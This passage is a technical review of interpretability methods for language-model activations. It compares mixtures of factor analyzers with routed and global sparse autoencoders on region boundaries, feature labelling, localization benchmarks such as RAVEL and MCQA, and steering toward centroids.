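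A missing copy of a concept's feature is the main danger for a monitor meant to detect that concept in all text. If the monitor covers 15 of 16 copies, it fails on the texts that the router sends to the remaining expert. These failures would be concentrated in one kind of text, so a test on other text might never reveal them. In a mixture of factor analyzers, the concept's direction may lie almost entirely outside the span of a chart's ten loadings, in which case no combination of the chart's coordinates can detect it.

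A monitor can measure a fixed direction in the full activation instead of using each local model's coordinates. This often makes sense because later layers apply the same weights to activations from every region. Apart from the effect of normalisation, adding a given vector therefore changes the immediate input to those weights in the same way everywhere. Later nonlinear steps can still respond differently, so researchers would have to add the vector in several regions and compare the effects on the model's output.

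### Global dictionaries are not unique either

Defenders of local models can reply that the features of a global SAE are also partly arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, about 30 per cent of features were shared between runs. TopK SAEs were less stable than those trained with a sparsity penalty, even at similar sparsity.

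Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first and found that many features divide further. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

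These results count against treating any one SAE's dictionary as the complete list of a model's concepts. A global dictionary still has a practical advantage over an atlas, because any two activations can be compared within one training run. A monitor built on a global SAE may need to be rebuilt after retraining, but it does not need a separate version for each region.

It is also unclear whether an atlas is more stable between runs. Rotating a factor analyzer's loadings leaves its subspace unchanged, but the subspace still depends on which activations the component covers. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, the spacing between learned centroids varied greatly with the method used to choose the initial centroids. For a direct comparison with the 30 per cent figure for SAEs, one could train two mixtures with different seeds, match their components and measure the principal angles between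 the matched subspaces.

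## Interpreting the assignment to a local model

An atlas describes an activation with a chart number and a list of coordinates. The same coordinate can stand for different things in different charts, so an explanation of the activation has to include why it was assigned to that chart.

### The shape of the regions

Under the nearest-centroid rule, an activation x belongs to chart a rather than chart b when

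$$\lVert x-\mu_a\rVert^2 < \lVert x-\mu_b\rVert^2 \iff 2(\mu_b-\mu_a)\cdot x < \lVert\mu_b\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_a\rVert^2$$

The squared length of x cancels, leaving a condition linear in x, so the boundary between the two regions is flat. A region consists of the points on the correct side of all its boundaries, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

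The linear router of a Switch SAE also produces flat walls. If w_a and w_b are the router's rows for two experts, expert a outscores expert b when

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot(x - b_{\text{router}}) > 0$$

All these boundaries pass through b_router, so the regions are cones. In a Scale SAE with two active experts out of 64, a pair runs when each member outscores each of the other 62. These 124 conditions are linear, so the region for each pair is also convex. But the region where a given expert runs is a union of many such regions and may not be convex.

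The walls of a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) are quadratic. Writing D_a² for the squared Mahalanobis distance from component a, the log of the ratio between two responsibilities is

$$\log\frac{r_a}{r_b} = \log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|C_a|}{|C_b|} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_a^2 - D_b^2\big)$$

Each distance uses its own component's covariance, so the squared terms cancel only if the two covariances are equal. In the earlier example, component 1 was a long horizontal ellipse around (0, 0) and component 2 an upright one around (3, 0). Setting the log ratio to zero gives the wall between them:

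$$(x_1 - 3.19)^2 - x_2^2 = 0.60$$

The boundary between the two components' regions is a hyperbola. On the horizontal axis, only the points between 2.41 and 3.96 belong to component 2, and the points on both sides belong to component 1. Component 2's region is connected but not convex. It contains (0, 5) and (0, −5) but not their midpoint, which is the centroid of component 1.

The shape of the boundary between two regions affects how simply a researcher can explain an assignment. If the boundary is flat, the choice between the regions depends on one direction and one threshold. If it is quadratic, the effect of moving in a given direction depends on the starting point, so no single direction always leads towards component 2. The formula can still separate the contributions of weight, volume and distance. A component with 100 times the weight of another gains only 4.6 in the log ratio, which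 is small when distances add up over thousands of coordinates.

### When a small change replaces the whole code

A small change in an activation usually alters the code of a TopK SAE only slightly. The weakest active feature may be replaced by the next strongest, while the others stay active. In a mixture of local linear models, an equally small change can move the activation into another model's region, which replaces all the directions used to describe it.

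| Assignment | Walls | Change in the code at a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | Flat | New centroid and new coordinates |
| Best plane | Quadratic | New centroid and new coordinates |
| Switch SAE | Flat | All k active features |
| Scale SAE | Flat | One of the active experts, with its features |
| MFA | Quadratic | Gradual, but often within a very narrow band |

A map between the two local models' coordinates can show how much of the change is only a change of coordinates, but the researcher first has to notice that the activation switched from one model to the other.

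The Switch SAE multiplies the chosen expert's output by its router probability. At the boundary between two experts' regions, the two leading experts have equal probabilities, so neither can exceed one half. Activations near a boundary are therefore hard to reconstruct unless the expert doubles its output there. This should lead training to favour confident assignments, and a low router probability indicates a doubtful one. The nearest-centroid rule does not favour confident assignments in this way, but a researcher can identify doubtful ones by comparing the distances to the two closest centroids.

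An MFA blends neighbouring components, but in a high-dimensional space the region where they blend may be very narrow. Suppose two components have equal weights and covariances, with a noise variance of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. Their centroids lie 64 units apart, in a direction that the loadings do not cover. Moving an activation one unit towards the second centroid changes the log ratio of their responsibilities by 64. The first component's responsibility therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over a distance of 0.07, about a thousandth of the gap between the centroids.

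If the activations came from these two Gaussians, almost none would lie in that band, because a typical one would be 32 standard deviations from the boundary. Ambiguous assignments would suggest that the data extend continuously from one component into the next, which could easily happen where several components share one concept.

Shafran and colleagues do not report how concentrated the responsibilities are in their large mixtures. The exponential of the entropy could measure this as an effective number of components per activation. For example, responsibilities of 0.82 and 0.18 correspond to 1.6 components. They also do not report whether two training runs with different random seeds group the same activations together. Because component numbers are arbitrary, a test could take all pairs of activations that share a component in one run and count how many also share one in the other. If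 few did, an explanation of the assignment would apply only to one training run.

### What an inactive feature means

In an ordinary TopK SAE, a feature is inactive because its score was not among the k highest. In a Switch SAE, a feature can also be inactive because its expert never ran. With 32 equally used experts, the SAE does not score a given feature for 31 of every 32 activations, so a zero usually means that the router sent the activation to a different expert.

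A feature list can avoid the ambiguity by recording each feature as active, scored but inactive, or not scored. A researcher could also apply a feature's encoder row to every activation, which takes only one dot product each. But training never fitted that row to activations from other experts' regions, so a high score there may not mean that the concept is present.

An MFA has a related problem, because a loading's coefficient is small whenever its component has little responsibility. Even when the component has full responsibility, a coordinate of zero means only that the activation is average for its region. For example, Shafran and colleagues found a region in Llama-3.1-8B that covers film genres, with loadings that separate themes within that subject. An activation with zero on all of these loadings would still be about film genres, because the centroid represents the shared subject.

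### What the regions of an MFA contain

The simplest way to explain an assignment is to label the region. Shafran and colleagues sampled components from their 12 mixtures and gave GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, 25 contexts with high likelihood under each component. GPT-5-mini labelled a component narrow if the contexts shared the same token or a fixed phrase, and broad if different tokens fitted one theme. One narrow component in Llama centres on the token "National", and its loadings reflect the contexts in which the word occurs.

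In both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the share of narrow components rose with the number of components K. The balance shifted towards narrow components in Gemma, but most of Llama's components were still broad at K = 32,000. Shafran and colleagues suggest that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning, perhaps because the models differ in normalisation and attention design. The cause is uncertain because the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in size. The rise with K is less surprising, since a mixture with only 1,000 components has to group many words in the same component.

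They also labelled the two ends of each loading separately, because its sign is arbitrary. For each end, GPT-5-mini read the 12 contexts with the most extreme coordinates and decided whether they shared a meaning (semantic) or a form (syntactic), based on whether the pattern would survive a paraphrase. Loadings were more often semantic in broad components and more often syntactic in narrow ones. Semantic loadings also became more common as K grew.

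Because of these two trends, an explanation has to rely less on the assignment and more on the coordinates. An assignment to a narrow component is easy to justify but adds little information beyond the input text, so what the model has computed about the context must be in the coordinates. A broad component gives a more informative assignment that is harder to justify.

Human annotators repeated part of the labeling to check it. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

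| Task | Items | Kappa between humans | Kappa between GPT-5-mini and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad or narrow component | 29 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Semantic or syntactic loading | 58 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Annotators had instructions to check whether the token was the same in every example. This is close to a mechanical rule, which makes a perfect score easier to reach. The score supports the counts of broad and narrow components, but not the finer descriptions of what each component is about.

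The three human annotators agreed little on the loadings, even though they were graduate students in language processing. GPT-5-mini passed a statistical test for replacing any one of them. Because the humans agreed so little, passing shows only that the model did no worse than they did at an unclear task. The task may be hard partly because the axes of the loadings are determined only up to a rotation.

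The sample size is also unclear. Shafran and colleagues describe 250 components from each mixture, which would make 3,000 for 12 mixtures, but they give a total of 600.

A more general limitation is that the labels come from high-likelihood contexts, which lie near a Gaussian's centroid. The labels therefore describe the middle of a region, but the assignments near its boundary most need explanation. Annotators could instead read contexts from the whole range of likelihoods and report how far from the centroid the label still holds.

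### Concepts that cover several regions

Shafran and colleagues argue that a broad concept often occupies a group of neighbouring components. For example, components for emotions such as happiness and surprise lie close together. To measure how common this is, they took 670 components from their mixtures with 8,000 components and found the three centroids nearest to each. GPT-5-mini then read contexts from all four components and counted how many neighbours shared the original component's theme.

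| Neighbours with the same theme | Share of components |
|---|---|
| At least one | 61% |
| At least two | 36% |
| All three | 20% |

On average, 1.17 of the three neighbours, or 39 per cent, shared the component's theme. If each neighbour had matched independently at that rate, 77 per cent of components would have had at least one match and only 6 per cent would have had three. The actual matches are less evenly spread, with some components in dense thematic groups and 39 per cent with no matching neighbour.

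The study lacks a comparison with randomly chosen components, which would show how readily the judge finds a shared theme. If the judge rarely found one among random components, the evidence for thematic neighbourhoods would be much stronger. The judge's instructions were to be conservative but also to accept themes that were related rather than identical. Shafran and colleagues report no human check of these particular judgements.

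The figures also suggest that switches between components with the same theme and switches between unrelated components would both be common. Switching to a component with the same theme does less damage to an explanation. But the study chose neighbours by the distance between centroids, whereas an MFA also uses covariance to assign activations. The component with the second-highest responsibility would better indicate where an activation might switch.

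Appapogu and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and looking for its component. They trained an MFA with 9,000 components and gave component k the score

$$s_k = \operatorname{mean}_{x\in P}\, r_k(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x\in N}\, r_k(x)$$

where P holds activations with the concept and N holds activations without it. They then selected the component with the highest score. A score of 1 would mean that the component takes every positive example and no negative ones.

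This procedure works best when one component covers the whole concept. If four components shared the positive examples equally, none could score above 0.25, even if together they separated the concept perfectly. Since responsibilities are additive, a researcher could sum them across neighbouring components and score the group, which would explain the assignment better than its highest-scoring member alone.

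### Whether experts follow human categories

The training objective of a routed SAE rewards low reconstruction error and a balanced load, neither of which requires regions that a person would recognise. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained an autoencoder with one shared encoder and several small decoders as experts. It compared a version in which known class labels guided the choice of expert with one in which the router learned its own division. The learned division consistently gave a lower reconstruction loss, and its groups were closer to linearly separable. Human categories were therefore not the best division for reconstruction even when labels were available, and a router trained on language-model activations has no labels to guide it.

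There is little evidence about what the experts in routed SAEs specialise in. In the earlier test on past-tense verbs, a few experts handled most of the tokens when several ran at once. Xu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of specialisation, but they show no comparable curve for other tokens, so the same experts might handle most tokens of every kind. The load-balancing loss should prevent that, which makes their interpretation plausible, and repeating the test on a random sample of tokens would be enough to check it. The concentration was also weaker with 16 active experts than with two, four or eight.

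Verb tokens also shared active features more often when several experts ran, which Xu and colleagues regard as another sign of specialisation. But overlap would tend to grow with the number of active experts even without specialisation, because tokens can share features only if they share an expert. If the router chose among their 64 experts at random, two tokens would share an expert 1.6 per cent of the time with one active expert, 6 per cent with two and over 99 per cent with 16. The measured overlap would have to exceed the level expected from random routing to count as evidence of specialisation.

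In one example, Xu and colleagues examined the token "apples" in a sentence about liking apples and hating oranges. The router selected eight experts, and the researchers labelled each of the strongest features based on the five tokens that activated it most.

| Expert | Labels of its features among the eight strongest |
|---|---|
| 0 | Plural nouns; plants; countable nouns; fruits |
| 50 | Apple/iOS (two features) |
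| 53 | No single meaning |
| 61 | Words ending in "s" |

Expert 0 mixes grammar with botany, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as imperfect specialisation. Expert 50 looks more coherent, but its two features concern Apple the technology company, and the sentence is about fruit. Xu and colleagues present this as an ability to capture related concepts, but it could equally mean that the router responded to the word regardless of its meaning. In that case, saying that the token belongs to the Apple expert would describe the assignment correctly but mislead readers about the text.

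### Word senses as a test of routing

*Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tested this distinction on a larger scale in mixture-of-experts language models, using about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. If routing depended only on the word's spelling, the experts chosen for the two sentences would be equally similar in both kinds of pair.

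They counted the experts that the two sentences had in common at each layer and corrected for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 8 × 8/256 = 0.25 experts on average. If two sentences share four experts, the score is (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.48.

The selected experts overlapped less when a word was used in different senses than when it was used in the same sense, both in DeepSeek-R1 and in two versions of Mixtral, an earlier model with eight experts per layer. All three differences were statistically significant, and the gap grew with model size. Routing in these models therefore depends partly on meaning. However, the prompts explicitly asked for a definition of the word in context, which may have made its sense unusually prominent. Olson and colleagues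 point out that DeepSeek-R1 has many more experts than Mixtral, so its larger gap may come from a finer division among experts rather than from a more capable model.

They also report that a small set of experts tends to process tokens connected with doubt or hypothesis testing. This evidence is weaker because all the text came from one simulated laboratory task, and the same experts often processed ordinary words from the task, such as "reactor" and "microscope".

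The word-sense test would transfer easily to a routed SAE. A researcher could collect activations for "apple" the fruit and "Apple" the company in matched sentences and compare which experts the SAE selects. Since the language model's activations reflect context, an SAE router that failed to separate the senses would be discarding information present in its input.

### Explaining a router with sparse features

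An expert can be sensitive to meaning without having a single subject. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose in *RouterInterp* that each expert in a language model handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics. One expert in their study responds both to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

They give two reasons to expect that experts won't match topics one to one. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. A loss that balances traffic within each batch may also spread one topic over many experts if the batch covers only a few topics. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the two models they tested, because its training batches contained about 4 million tokens.

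The proposal was tested by taking the 20 SAE features that best predicted each expert's selection and grouping descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster, whereas 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 for OLMoE. The experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but far from limited to one subject. The count depends on how finely the clustering divides topics, since a broad field such as medicine could cover several clusters.

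Their method for explaining an expert, also called RouterInterp, has three steps:

1. Estimate how much removing each SAE feature would affect whether the router selects the expert, and keep the 45 features with the largest effects. Each feature can belong to only one expert's list.
2. For each feature, collect contexts where it is active and the router selects the expert, and contexts where it is active but the router does not.
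3. Give both sets to a language model, which writes one description of when the router selects the expert.

The contrast in the second step helps because it isolates what distinguishes the selected contexts from others with the same feature. A second language model uses each description to predict whether the expert is selected in new contexts, and the expert is selected in 15 per cent of them. The description's score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted selections that are correct) and recall (the share of real selections that are predicted).

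| Method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Description from the contexts where the expert's output is strongest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Predicting that the router always selects the expert would score 0.26, so the token lists are only slightly better than no explanation. RouterInterp's descriptions are clearly better but still incomplete. In one setting for gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.64, so more than half of the predicted selections were wrong and the descriptions missed about a third of the real ones.

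Lasy and colleagues applied the method to these two language models and not to a routed SAE. The extension should be straightforward for a linear router. Suppose a global SAE rebuilds the activation from features with directions f_m and strengths z_m. The difference between two experts' scores then splits into a sum:

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot(x - b_{\text{router}}) = \sum_m z_m\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot f_m + \text{remainder}$$

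The remainder contains the offsets and the global SAE's reconstruction error. If a past-tense feature contributes 2.0, a legal-prose feature −0.6 and the remainder −0.1, expert a leads by 1.3. Without the past-tense feature, expert b would lead by 0.7, so the verb's tense explains the choice between them. An MFA has no equally simple sum because its quadratic terms make each feature's effect depend on which others are present.

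This approach uses a dictionary that applies everywhere to explain the division into regions, so a researcher who chose a routed SAE to avoid training a wide global dictionary would still need to train or borrow one. RouterInterp would be easiest to try on Bistras and Johnson's NR-SAE, because its dictionaries follow the Gemma model's own router. A description of when Gemma selects an expert would therefore also explain when the corresponding dictionary applies.

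## Tests of interpretability, localization and steering

Because a region can have a clear label without affecting the language model's behavior, Shafran and colleagues tested their mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) in three ways. They measured how much of an activation's description people could interpret, checked whether components and loadings captured particular variables that the language model uses, and tried to change its output by moving activations towards a centroid. For routed SAEs, the evidence covers only the interpretability of individual features.

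### The interpretability fraction

An MFA that uses one component rebuilds an activation from two vectors, the centroid μ_k and the local offset W_kẑ_k. An SAE uses one vector for each active feature. The interpretability fraction is the share of these vectors' total length that comes from interpretable ones:

$$\text{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

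Here 𝓘 is the set of vectors that a judge accepts as interpretable. If the centroid has length 6, the offset has length 4, and the judge accepts only the centroid, the fraction is 0.6.

Shafran and colleagues described 50 activations from The Pile for each method, using MFA mixtures of 8,000 components and the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. The average fraction was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for the SAEs, each with a spread of 0.2. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the two figures measure slightly different things.

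Descriptions with fewer vectors can more easily score well on this measure. An MFA gets the full score if two vectors pass, while an SAE with 50 active features comes close to 1 only if nearly all of them do. Shafran and colleagues want to favor short descriptions because they think a good description should have only a few interpretable parts. But k-means would have an even greater advantage, since it uses only one vector. With one centroid for every common word, it could score close to 1, even though we would learn little from it beyond the word itself.

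The judging also differed. For the local offset, graduate students compared an activation with its ten nearest neighbours in the component's coordinates and with the ten farthest points. They accepted the offset if the activation shared a concept with its neighbours that was absent or much weaker among the farthest points. This test is lenient because the farthest points are easier to tell apart from the neighbours than random points from the same component would be.

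An SAE feature passed only if a language model judged that the feature's description related to the token in its context. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of automatically written feature labels. The model's judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators on 100 items (a kappa of 0.61). However, the descriptions are based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they may not fit weaker activations. A feature that consistently tracks sentence structure could also fail because its description seems irrelevant to the token.

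The students judged all ten loadings together, which makes sense because the individual loadings are arbitrary under rotation. An SAE's features could be grouped in the same way, with the strongest feature as the anchor and the sum of the others as the offset. Each method would then have one anchor and one offset, and the same neighbour test could apply to both offsets.

The formula also omits the SAE's offset vector, while an MFA's centroid includes the mean shared by all activations. If that mean is large, accepting the centroid credits the MFA with a part of the activation that is not specific to the region.

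Shafran and colleagues report that, on average, 75 per cent of active SAE features were not interpretable from the context. The interpretable quarter supplied about 29 per cent of the total length, so these features were only slightly stronger than the rest. Dropping the weakest features would therefore probably not make the SAE's description much easier to read.

### Automated scores for routed features

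Mudide et al. and Xu et al. used the same public scoring tool. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the feature is active in new passages. The tool reports accuracy separately for passages at different activation strengths and for random passages in which the feature is inactive.

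Mudide and colleagues scored 1,000 random features for interpretability. Switch SAE features were about as interpretable as TopK SAE features when the SAEs used the same compute. At equal width, the judge recognised more of the passages in which a feature was active for Switch SAEs than for TopK SAEs, but it also more often predicted that a feature was active when it wasn't. Mudide and colleagues suspect that the Switch SAE contains duplicates of frequent features, which are easy to detect but prone to false positives.

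Routing is a plausible explanation. Suppose several experts each have a feature for commas. The description "commas" fits every copy, but each copy can be active only when the router selects its expert. A random passage in which one copy is inactive may still contain commas that the router sent to another expert, and the judge will then wrongly predict that the copy is active.

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the Scale SAE scored higher than every baseline, both on passages that activated the feature and on those that did not. Broader descriptions alone could not produce this result, since they would raise accuracy on active passages and lower it on inactive ones. But the dense baselines again had only 768 features, which probably forced each feature to cover several concepts. The lead over the Switch SAE is more informative because the two are equally wide, although the Switch SAE may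 have been poorly trained.

### How the localization tests work

A localization test looks for the part of an activation that holds one particular variable. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such tests. One of its tasks, multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), uses simple questions whose answers appear in the prompt. For example, the prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its colour and lists gray, black, white and brown as options A to D. The model should answer D.

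The variable to find is the position of the correct answer, here the fourth. The researcher takes a second prompt, called the counterfactual, in which the options are lettered P to S and the second is correct. The language model processes both prompts. The researcher then takes the part of the counterfactual run's activation that supposedly holds the position and copies it into the original run.

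If that part holds only the position, the model should now answer B, the second letter in the original prompt. If it holds the answer letter, the model should answer Q. If it holds nothing relevant, the answer should stay D. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the model gives the expected answer.

When the part is a linear subspace, with perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of B, the new activation is

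$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + BB^\top\big(h_{\text{counterfactual}} - h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

For instance, if the original activation is (1, 4), the counterfactual is (3, 0), and B contains only the first axis, the result is (3, 4).

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains B directly to make the expected answer as likely as possible after the swap. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) keeps a fixed list of vectors and learns which to swap. In the results below, "DBM" means a mask over the activation's coordinates. PCA, SAEs and MFA find their vectors without labels, but the evaluation then uses a DBM mask to choose among those vectors. Every method therefore uses labelled examples at some stage.

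*HyperDAS* (2025) describes the RAVEL task as a test of whether a method can localize and disentangle the attributes of an entity, such as a city. The two parts of the RAVEL score measure whether a swap changes the chosen attribute, such as the city's continent, and whether it leaves other attributes unchanged.

Shafran and colleagues ran MFA on both tasks and took the scores of the other methods from Mueller and colleagues. Each score is for the method's best layer.

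| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position (MCQA) | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
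| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position (MCQA) | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

On RAVEL, MFA scored higher than PCA and the SAEs in all six cases, higher than DBM in five, and slightly higher than DAS on continents. On MCQA, it scored higher than the SAEs in both models but higher than PCA only in Gemma, and it trailed DAS by 12 points in one model and 21 in the other.

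The RAVEL differences are probably more substantial than they look. A swap that changes nothing always preserves the other attributes, and it also gets the chosen attribute right when the two cities share it. If the score averages these two parts, such a swap would score at least 50. In Llama's last layers, the SAE scores settle at about 62.5 for continent, 55.7 for language and 50.5 for country. Swaps that change nothing should produce this order, since cities share a continent more often than a language, and a language more often than a country. MFA scores about 19, 12 and 12 points above these levels, compared with 12, 1 and 4 for PCA and 19, 13 and 14 for DAS.

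### Training data and the choice of settings

Shafran and colleagues fitted the small MFAs in this comparison to the benchmark's own training data, one for each layer. The MFAs had 25 or 50 components of rank 10 or 20 for RAVEL, and 100 or 250 components of rank 25 or 50 for MCQA. The public SAEs were trained on general text, so MFA's lead over them could come from the method, the training data or both. Comparing MFA with an SAE trained on the same prompts would separate the two explanations.

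PCA is a fairer comparison because Mueller and colleagues used the benchmark's training data to create features as well as to select them. MFA leads PCA by 7 to 16 points on RAVEL. On MCQA, it is 2.3 points ahead in Gemma and 3.8 behind in Llama.

Differences this small on MCQA mean little. The whole dataset has 260 questions, so even testing on all of them would give a standard error of almost three points at 75 per cent accuracy. Shafran and colleagues used only the validation split and reported the best combination of rank and number of components on that same split, which tends to inflate the score. A mixture of 250 components also has nearly as many components as the dataset has questions.

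The comparison also depends on taking the best layer. Between layers 16 and 17 of Gemma, accuracy on MCQA rises from 36 to 80 per cent for MFA, from 37 to 78 for PCA and from 54 to 82 for DBM. The shared rise is good evidence that the answer position becomes available there. Averaged over all 26 layers, however, MFA scores 50.9, close to the SAEs' 51.0 and below PCA's 53.9 and DBM's 62.6. MFA finds the variable at the right layer, but it does not keep its advantage over PCA and the SAEs across the network.

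Another oddity is that MFA's RAVEL scores stay near their maximum up to the last layer, where those of the SAEs and DBM fall. By then, little or no attention remains to carry a change from the city's token to the position where the model predicts the next word. The late scores therefore probably come from the final token, where the activation is already close to the answer. The benchmark keeps the best token position at each layer, and Shafran and colleagues do not report which position that was. But this does not account for MFA's high scores overall, because its best scores in the first five layers are at most about three points lower.

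### Centroids, loadings and the need for regions

Shafran and colleagues then removed parts of the MFA to find out which held the variables. In one version, the mask could select only centroids. Another replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer of the same rank, which has loadings but no division into regions. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Continent | Language | Country | Answer position (MCQA) |
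|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MFA | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| Centroids only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| Single factor analyzer | Same as MFA | Same as MFA | Same as MFA | 35.0 |

The centroids alone are enough on RAVEL. Shafran and colleagues conclude that an activation's region captures these attributes, which is plausible if cities cluster by geography. But the single factor analyzer does equally well without any regions, so RAVEL provides no evidence that locality is necessary, and the MFA's lead over PCA there must have another cause. Factor analysis fits a separate noise variance for each coordinate, which may help. The mask also selects from only 10 or 20 directions, which may make the search easier when training data is limited.

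On MCQA, the centroids alone fail, so the answer position must be encoded mainly in the variation within regions. The single factor analyzer also fails, scoring 35.0 per cent in Gemma and 34.8 per cent in Llama. For comparison, PCA, the SAEs and MFA score between 33 and 34 per cent in Llama's worst layer. Shafran and colleagues take the single analyzer's failure as evidence that harder tasks need local models.

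Global PCA contradicts this explanation, because it has no regions either yet reaches 77.9 per cent in Gemma and 74.3 per cent in Llama. The more likely problem is low rank. A single analyzer had at most 50 directions, while the mixtures had between 2,500 and 12,500 loadings in total, more than the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma activation. PCA can also supply many more than 50 directions. Training single factor analyzers with ranks of several hundred or more would show whether the problem was a lack of locality or too few directions.

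A related task gives further reason to doubt that regions are needed. Mueller and colleagues also looked for the answer position in ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions with the same multiple-choice format. PCA with a mask scored 81 in Gemma and 83 in Llama, while DAS scored 88 and 84. A global linear model can therefore come close to the best supervised method on this variable, at least in Llama.

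### Steering towards a centroid

Steering means changing an activation while the model runs, in order to change what it writes. Shafran and colleagues moved the activation x part of the way towards a centroid μ. For an SAE, they used the standard method of adding a multiple of a feature's direction f:

$$x_{\text{MFA}} = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu, \qquad x_{\text{SAE}} = x + \alpha f$$

In the MFA formula, α runs from 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the centroid.

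The steering test covered 250 centroids or features for each method at two layers of each model. The model wrote eight continuations of the prompt "I think that" at each of about 15 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the intended concept and for how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength, so a high score requires doing well on both. Because some SAE features suppress a concept, each SAE feature could also be steered in the opposite direction if that worked better.

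MFA's median score was roughly double the SAEs' on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although its results at layer 8 of Llama were weak. Larger mixtures did not consistently score higher. In most settings MFA also beat difference-in-means, which steers with the difference between the average activations on texts with and without a concept.

Prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, both did better than MFA. For prompting, the researchers added a sentence announcing the concept before "I think that". This needs no access to activations, so a user who only wants text about a topic has little reason to steer with a centroid.

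MFA outperformed SAEs because its outputs expressed the concept more strongly, though they were somewhat less fluent. The next table gives average fluency at the steering strength with the best final score.

| Method | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.967 | 1.004 | 0.938 | 0.962 |
| Difference-in-means | 1.002 | 1.003 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
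| Prompting | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.927 | 0.958 | 0.933 | 0.863 |
| MFA, 1,000 components | 0.869 | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.954 |
| MFA, 8,000 components | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| MFA, 32,000 components | 0.841 | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.892 |

The loss of fluency was clearer on Gemma, where MFA also had its largest gains. The smallest mixture was the most fluent of the three in every setting.

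The tests did not use the same concepts for every method. The judge rated each centroid and each SAE feature against its own description, and a broad theme such as film genres is easier to recognise in a short continuation than a narrow grammatical pattern. MFA's higher concept scores may therefore partly reflect easier concepts. Difference-in-means was tested on the SAE descriptions, so it shared any such disadvantage. Appapogu and colleagues' procedure, which starts with a concept and finds the matching component, would allow every method to be tested on the same list of concepts.

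The prompt "I think that" also suits interpolation. Moving halfway towards a centroid removes half of the original activation, which loses little information after so few words. In the middle of a long answer, it could erase information about the subject, the speaker or the grammar. Steering with an SAE direction adds to the original activation without removing any of it.

### Position or direction

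Shafran and colleagues argue that centroids work because they are positions in activation space. To test this, they swapped the steering formulas between 100 centroids from the largest mixture and 100 SAE features at layer 18 of Gemma.

| Steering with | Interpolation | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroids | 0.24 ± 0.20 | 0.124 ± 0.14 |
| SAE features | 0.177 ± 0.19 | 0.195 ± 0.21 |

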